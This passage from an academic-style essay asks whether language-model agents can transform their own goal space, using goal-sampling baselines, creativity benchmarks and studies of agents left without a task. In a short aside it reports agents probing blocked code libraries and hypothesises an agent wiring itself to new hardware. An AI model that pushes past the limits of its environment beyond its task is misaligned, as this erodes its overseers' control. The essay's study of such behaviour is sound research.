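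Artificial-life researchers have had trouble with behavioural tests before. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report that researchers largely agree on the behavioural hallmarks of evolution that never settles down, but agree less on the mechanisms that produce them. Banzhaf and colleagues note that a few computer models have passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution even though their long-term diversity falls far short of nature's, which has led people to question the test. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor discusses a simple program, published by Hintze in 2019, that supposedly meets every requirement anyone has proposed. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) still calls for concrete definitions and robust measures.

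If a simple system passes a test, either the test is too weak or the property is less remarkable than people thought. This could be true of the five signs. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a complete set of terms and tests for motion, but hides them in its software until a timer unlocks them after 30 days. On day 31 the robot starts to pursue motion, forms a whole family of goals, treats its old goals differently and neglects the cups to play with the ball, all without hearing from anyone. An observer who did not know about the hidden software could find all five signs. Yet the robot contributed nothing to the unlocking, whether or not that counts as a change of rules.

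### What only the agent's internals can settle

Two of the false positives, a changed search method and an incomplete model, raise the question of whether the agent's earlier machinery could already represent the new goal. An observer with a saved copy of the earlier agent can apply the test from section 2 by giving the copy that goal. If the copy can pursue the goal and check the result, the apparent transformation was exploration. Failure is ambiguous, because the copy may have no way to represent motion, or it may have one that the observer's request did not activate. The robot with the timer would fail on day 29 even though its software already contained everything it needed.

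Only an inspection of the internals could exclude these two possibilities. This would be easy for the simple robot. An inspector would see that neither its goal format nor its achievement test allows for motion, but would also have to search the rest of the software for any unused term or test.

Inspection could also reveal an old end that the observer had missed, such as a general reward for unusual events. An observer testing the robot from outside can check each end they suspect, but may never think of them all. With access to the robot's internals, they could trace which scores led it to choose the new goal and test whether it would still choose that goal if those scores changed.

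A long enough record of behaviour will expose noise, so the observer does not usually need to inspect the robot's internals. Inspection may not help much with a copied goal, because a term for motion could look the same inside the robot whether the robot had constructed it or received it from a peer. The observer would need a record of the robot's messages and training data, or reruns without them, to trace the term's origin.

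Even full access to an agent's internals does not always show whether its goal space has changed. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs accept exactly the same goals, so an inspector has to rely on the details of the agent's design. This is harder with a neural network, because training determines how it represents its goals, and its designers may not know which numbers inside it to look at. Espírito Santo and colleagues avoid the problem in their thought experiment by letting the theorist see into the minds of both the client and the assistant, but they point out that practical research offers no such access.

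## Do language-model agents show the signature?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model writes and adds the results to the model's next input. Some agents have taken up projects that nobody assigned, such as improving an algorithm based on the behaviour of ants. There is little evidence so far that any agent has changed its goal space, but researchers did not design the existing experiments to detect such a change.

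The five signs in section 6 are hard to apply to language-model agents. An inspector could read the simple robot's goal format and see that it left out motion, and Colas and colleagues could list every goal that IMAGINE could imagine. Nobody wrote an equivalent list for a language model. Its rules are implicit in billions of numbers, and its training text already describes a vast range of human goals. A model given the goal of keeping a ball moving for a minute can restate it, plan for it and write a program to test it. An observer will struggle to find a goal that the old rules could not express.

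### Where the goal space ends

Engineers did write down some of the rules, in the software that surrounds the model. A model whose software never passes it a temperature cannot have a testable goal about warmth, like the position-only agent in section 2. The agent's tools, memory and incoming data therefore limit its goals, and an observer can read these limits. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* similarly describes open-ended agents as bounded by their implementation even though their behaviour appears unbounded.

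The model's own contribution is harder to delimit. On a wide reading, the goal space contains every goal that the agent could understand, act on and check if someone proposed it. This reading follows the test from section 2 and mostly describes the constraint rules (R). Under it, nearly every goal that people have described would count as old. On a narrow reading, the space contains only the goals that the agent would take up unprompted with appreciable probability. New goals would enter this space quite often, but many would enter only because the agent had started to search differently, so this reading mostly describes the traversal rules (T).

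### Estimating a baseline by sampling

An observer can at least estimate what an agent tends to propose before an experiment begins.

1. Fix the model version, the tools and the sampling settings.
2. Write many prompts that leave the choice of goal open, in varied wording and settings.
3. Run each prompt many times, including some long runs in which the agent's memory fills up.
4. Record each goal together with the condition under which the agent would count it as achieved.
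5. Group the goals that would succeed and fail in the same situations, and count each group.

If a kind of goal has probability p of appearing in one run, the chance that it never appears in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The table gives this chance for a few cases.

| Chance of the goal in one run | Missing after 100 runs | Missing after 1,000 runs | Missing after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
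| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The standard Good–Turing estimate also gives a rough idea of how much the sample has missed. It estimates the chance that the next run will produce an unseen kind of goal as roughly the share of runs whose kind of goal has appeared exactly once. If 120 of 1,000 runs each produced a kind of goal that no other run did, the next run has about a 12 per cent chance of producing another new kind, so an unfamiliar goal in that run would be unremarkable.

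This estimate holds only for the prompts and settings in the sample. It doesn't cover untried prompts or what the agent would propose after a month of experience. More fundamentally, sampling shows what an agent chooses, which can be much less than what it could pursue.

An experiment with a known goal space shows how large this gap can be. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models, each run about 50 times, on an adapted game. The player chooses which of six potions to brew and then guesses its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. After 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all the recipes. People explored the potions gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either kept brewing one potion they had solved or performed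 surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student would, helped only a little.

All six potions were on the list the models received, so none of their choices could show a transformed goal space. But an observer who had never seen the list, and saw only a model that kept choosing the same potion, could easily have concluded that only one goal was possible.

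Training can narrow the sample further. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 models on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the average distance between their meanings. GPT-5.4 scored highest, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. The paper also compared five base models, which only continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The extra training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words a model used over 40 answers from 296 to 97. The trained models can presumably still use the words they left out. If the same is true of goals, a baseline from an instruction-trained model will omit many goals that the model could still represent.

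Schapiro and colleagues found that none of the creativity tests they studied significantly predicted how much a model's answers to open-ended prompts varied, so these tests probably can't replace sampling as a way to estimate how widely a model's proposals range. The Divergent Association Task did predict the quality of creative writing, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Another test, which asks for one word that links three others, predicted little after the same control. High scores on the Divergent Association Task are also easy to produce. A simple program that picks distant words one at a time scored 94.1, well above the averages for people (78.4) and language models (81.1).

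These results also count against treating a goal's distance from earlier goals as a sign of transformation. An agent can use a fixed procedure to produce something far from its usual output, and go on producing much the same thing.

### Language models as sources of goals

IMAGINE depended on a programmed social partner for its words. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) suggested that a language model could do part of the partner's job. They regard language models as imperfect models of human culture, from which an agent could learn common sense and get ideas for goals. Other researchers had already used a language model to suggest creative goals in the video game Minecraft.

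Boden's caveat about the adult who slips key ideas into a conversation applies strongly to this arrangement, since the ideas can now come from a large part of written culture. Colas and colleagues saw a related danger in cultural knowledge. It can save an agent time, for example by directing it to the kitchen to find knives, but it can also make a learner give up on promising ideas, as when support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They proposed that agents should test the output of their language models and be able to edit those models in light of the results. Their paper set out a research programme and reported no experiments.

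*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) presents a working agent of this kind, LMA3, which uses a language model to generate its own goals and compute its own rewards. An earlier system, ELLM, also asks a language model for goals, but it considers only goals verifiable from a single state of the world. The simple robot had the same restriction, and in section 6 it was the axiom on which all the robot's other rules depended. LMA3, by contrast, can look back over a whole stretch of behaviour and describe what it achieved. It can also chain goals together, which IMAGINE could not do, and use those chains as parts of longer ones.

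Setting goals over stretches of behaviour instead of single states is a fairly deep change of rules, but researchers made it when they designed a new agent. Within LMA3, chaining produces endless combinational novelties because each new chain can become part of another. The component that describes the agent's behaviour also needs some advance information about what the agent could achieve, which *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* acknowledges as a limit on open-ended learning.

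### How well models combine ideas

If language models mostly supply new combinations, it matters how good they are at making them. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called Kombine. Its 2026 revision covers 35 models and 75 people. Participants receive two unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and have to connect them in one of three ways.

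In the association task, people and models link the two things through a chain of true statements. In the analogy task, they find a shared structure and use it to invent something. One model's answer compared barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites in a mattress cover, and turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales. In the blending task, they find a general description that fits both things and invent a concept with features of each. The table shows how often people and models produced a valid connection.

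| Task | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The people were ordinary online participants, and any item they skipped counted as a failure. Language models also judged the responses. On the analogy and blending tasks, a panel of three models agreed with human judgement on 75 per cent of the items where the panel was unanimous. The comparison with people is therefore rough, but it does not support the idea that models are poor at combination.

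The models' main difficulty with blending was finding a general description that fits both concepts. For photosynthesis and bread, one leading model proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits only bread. Once a model had a valid description, it described a coherent new concept 97.1 per cent of the time. This weakness may matter for goals, because a new general term, such as one for motion, makes a family of goals possible, which a single odd combination does not. However, Kombine did not test goals, and a general description of two familiar things need not change any rule.

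Schapiro and colleagues also found that 412 of 2,070 invented concepts (about one in five) shared at least two properties with a concept that another model had invented from the same pair. Models from the same provider were 2.3 times as likely to overlap in this way as models from different providers. If several models independently proposed the same strange goal, their common training text would be a more likely explanation than a separate change of rules in each model.

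### Can a model of human language go beyond it?

*On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, argues that present agents cannot reach transformational creativity. An agent that uses only the tools its developers supplied works within their conception of the task. Newer agents can write their own tools, which in theory would let them transform the space. But a language model writes each new tool in a single action, by predicting likely text, so the tool comes from a probabilistic model of what people have already written. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that such a tool fills a gap in the existing space without transforming it. They allow an exception for a model whose further training has pushed it away from the human patterns it learned.

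They make the same point by describing how a model uses its examples. It can interpolate between them or extrapolate beyond them, but transformation requires what they call hyperpolation, leaving the dimensions along which the examples vary. A painter who had seen only realistic pictures would extrapolate by painting an even more realistic one, and hyperpolate by giving up the aim of depicting anything.

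The argument is strongest for a model that answers once, without tools. Even then, it shows that some outputs are unlikely, which is a fact about T. A language model normally gives every string of words some probability, however small, unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones. It is weaker for an agent that acts over many steps, because the agent's route also depends on what happens in its environment:

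P(route) = the product, over all steps t, of P(actionₜ | history) × P(resultₜ | history, actionₜ)

The language model determines the first factor. The environment determines the second, and the history includes earlier results as well as earlier actions.

Suppose a language model controls the robot, and at the start of a fresh run it has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing to roll the ball along a particular groove in the floor. In one run in ten, the robot happens to drop the ball, sees it follow the groove and saves a note about it. If the model proposes the goal in a fifth of the runs that contain the note, the goal will appear in about one run in 50. This can happen even if no training text mentions the groove. The goals that an agent with memory and an environment arrives at therefore depend on more than a distribution over text.

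Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that the steps an agent takes shape its later prompts, and that ordinary steps can add up to a creative product. But they argue that notes and tools leave the model unchanged, so it processes them with the same probabilities as before. Most present agents do work this way, but a fixed rule can still lead agents with different histories to different goals, as argued in section 4.

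Rolling the ball along a groove would still be exploratory on the wide reading, because the model could have understood the goal on the first day. Tools make a stronger counterexample possible. Suppose the robot's software receives only positions, and the agent writes a program that connects it to a thermometer elsewhere in the building. Its achievement tests can now check whether a room is warm, so goals about warmth have become possible for the agent as a whole, even if every line of the program resembles code that people have written before. The code's human origin does not by itself make the change exploratory. But an observer who had counted "anything the agent can connect to" as part of the original space would classify it as exploration, so the boundary of that space has to be fixed in advance.

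*On the Creativity of AI Agents* also describes testing for transformational creativity as an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem. In some existing tests, examples vary along n dimensions and a model has to extend them to n + 1. But someone has to specify the extra dimension for each test, which is itself a transformational task. Franceschelli and Musolesi find it hard to imagine applying such tests across the growing range of uses for AI. They suggest that people may only recognise transformational creativity when it appears, for example as a new programming paradigm.

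Their pessimism concerns creativity in general, and the problem is smaller for the goals of one particular agent. The observer in section 6 only has to record the old rules, not specify the new dimension beforehand. Recording them is feasible for the tools and data but not for the language model, and a sampled baseline is a poor substitute. Their judgement may well hold, then, for changes inside the model.

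### Agents left without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time three times each without giving them a task. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's last message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agents could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, but they could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

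The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, such as trying to predict its next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and O3 took on projects in all their runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all of its runs.

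This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because there were only three runs per model and the sampling settings allowed little randomness. The agents also had some direction. Their prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included instructions to choose what to explore. The operator also influenced some runs. When one agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that it was there to explore without guidance. Another changed course after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn to a theorem in logic.

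A larger study suggests that many agents do very little with such freedom. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten mostly small or older models in four simulated public services, including a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing a budget. The agents could read the records, write files and run restricted code for up to 50 turns. Three of the four main prompts left the goal open, for example "You have no assigned task", and 1,800 of the 2,400 runs used one of these prompts.

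The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of the open-ended runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent. The same models did so in 16.0 per cent of runs in an empty environment, so giving them realistic material made no clear difference. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. Much of the output was trivial. One model, Apertus-8B, produced something in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs, but 64 per cent of its runs that left files contained only boilerplate such as "hello world".

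The two studies are hard to compare directly. Szeider used stronger models and a prompt that pressed them to explore. Kozachek and Srivastava come closer to the sampling procedure described above, since they varied the model, prompt and setting and repeated each combination 15 times. But they classified what the agents did, such as exploring or writing a file, not the content of each goal. Someone would still have to group the agents' self-chosen tasks by achievement condition before using them as a baseline.

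Neither study found agents working hard to change the limits of their software. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities. In the public-service runs, 0.7 per cent of turns involved testing the limits, mostly by reasoning about code libraries that the environment blocked. An agent could change its goal space in other ways, but these agents made little use of the most easily observed route, which is through new tools and new data.

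### The ant project and the five signs

The most promising case in these studies is a run of O3 that Szeider labels O3-B. It began by giving itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and chose ant colonies as a topic. In the algorithms that interested it, simulated ants mark good routes with a chemical, pheromone, that attracts other ants. While looking at how these algorithms fail, O3-B proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to repel ants from bad routes. Its formula divides by

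1 + τₙ^γ

where τₙ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ sets how sharply it acts. With no negative pheromone the formula divides by 1 and changes nothing, while a larger amount makes the route less attractive.

O3-B then analysed a small example with two routes, related the idea to a known technique in reinforcement learning, and proposed that negative pheromone could act as a shield against dangerous actions. It planned an experiment in a simulated grid, wrote the program and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes.

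Nobody asked for this, and O3 agents sent the operator fewer than one message per run on average. That makes O3-B a better candidate than the runs the operator helped shape, but it still shows little of the signature.

The first question is whether the old rules could express the goal. Nobody recorded what O3 could represent beforehand, but improving an algorithm by adding a penalty is a familiar kind of research goal, and O3-B compared its idea with existing penalties in reinforcement learning. Szeider describes the algorithm as novel but reports no search for earlier versions. Even if the algorithm was new to everyone, it is an artefact, and the goal of designing a new algorithm could be old.

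The later goals were to formalise the idea, analyse it, test it and fix the program. Each used negative pheromone, but this is weak evidence of the second sign, because the goals are steps in one project and the old description "do a research project on X" covers them without any new term. All six runs of O3 and GPT-5 followed that broad pattern. Better evidence would be an agent that applied a new standard to unrelated work, such as its notes on music.

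The third sign is weak at best. O3-B reinterpreted negative pheromone, its own invention, as a safety measure, but Szeider does not report any change in what the agent counted as success for its original objective of building a knowledge base.

The run could not show the fourth sign, a willingness to give up something else for the goal, because O3-B had no other task to neglect. An experimenter could give a similar agent assigned work with a clear score, probably for more than ten cycles, and see whether it kept returning to the ants when doing so lowered the score.

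No one removed the likely sources of the goal either. The phrase "continuous exploration" passed almost directly from the prompt into the agent's objective, so an obvious first step would be to rerun O3 many times without that phrase. The training text presumably contains a great deal about ant algorithms and about penalties in learning, and removing that material would be harder because it would require training a new model.

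O3-B also had only a partial achievement test. It could check that it had written a program, but it could not run the program to see whether the shield worked. Instead, it predicted from a thought experiment that the shielded agent would fail less often. By the definition in section 1, O3-B could test the goal "write a simulation of the shield" but could only describe the goal "make the shield reduce failures".

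The project is best classified as combinational novelty. It joins ant algorithms with penalties from reinforcement learning, and the goal space probably already contained the project.

### Unassigned goals and new ends

An agent can do something nobody asked for to serve a goal that somebody gave it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began automatically when the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent received no explicit task after that and chose what to do from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself, within a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance. Its choice to make a particular tool might surprise the user, but the designers had supplied the goals of maintenance and self-improvement.

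Szeider's agents are a less obvious case of the same thing. Their prompt asked them to explore, and almost any project would satisfy it. Their tendency to choose projects may also come from training, which Szeider suggests gave GPT-5 and O3 strong biases towards completing tasks and delivering results. An agent with such a bias could choose a topic that no engineer had foreseen and still pursue it for the sake of producing something.

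An experimenter could test whether the ant project was instrumental or a separate end by changing the supplied aim and nothing else. After an agent had worked on the project for some time, one group of copies could keep the original prompt, another could receive a prompt inviting them to stop whenever they liked, and a third could be told to keep the system idle. If the copies dropped the project as soon as exploration stopped being the aim, the project was probably instrumental. If they continued under all three prompts, even when that meant following the new instruction less well, that would be evidence of a separate end, although a habit of finishing whatever they had started could produce the same behaviour. The experimenter could check for this habit by letting the copies complete the project and seeing whether they took up related ones.

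The same distinction applies to agents that do research. If people set a laboratory's research priorities and leave an agent to carry out the work, the agent may choose many experiments that nobody specified, but those experiments still serve the priorities people set.
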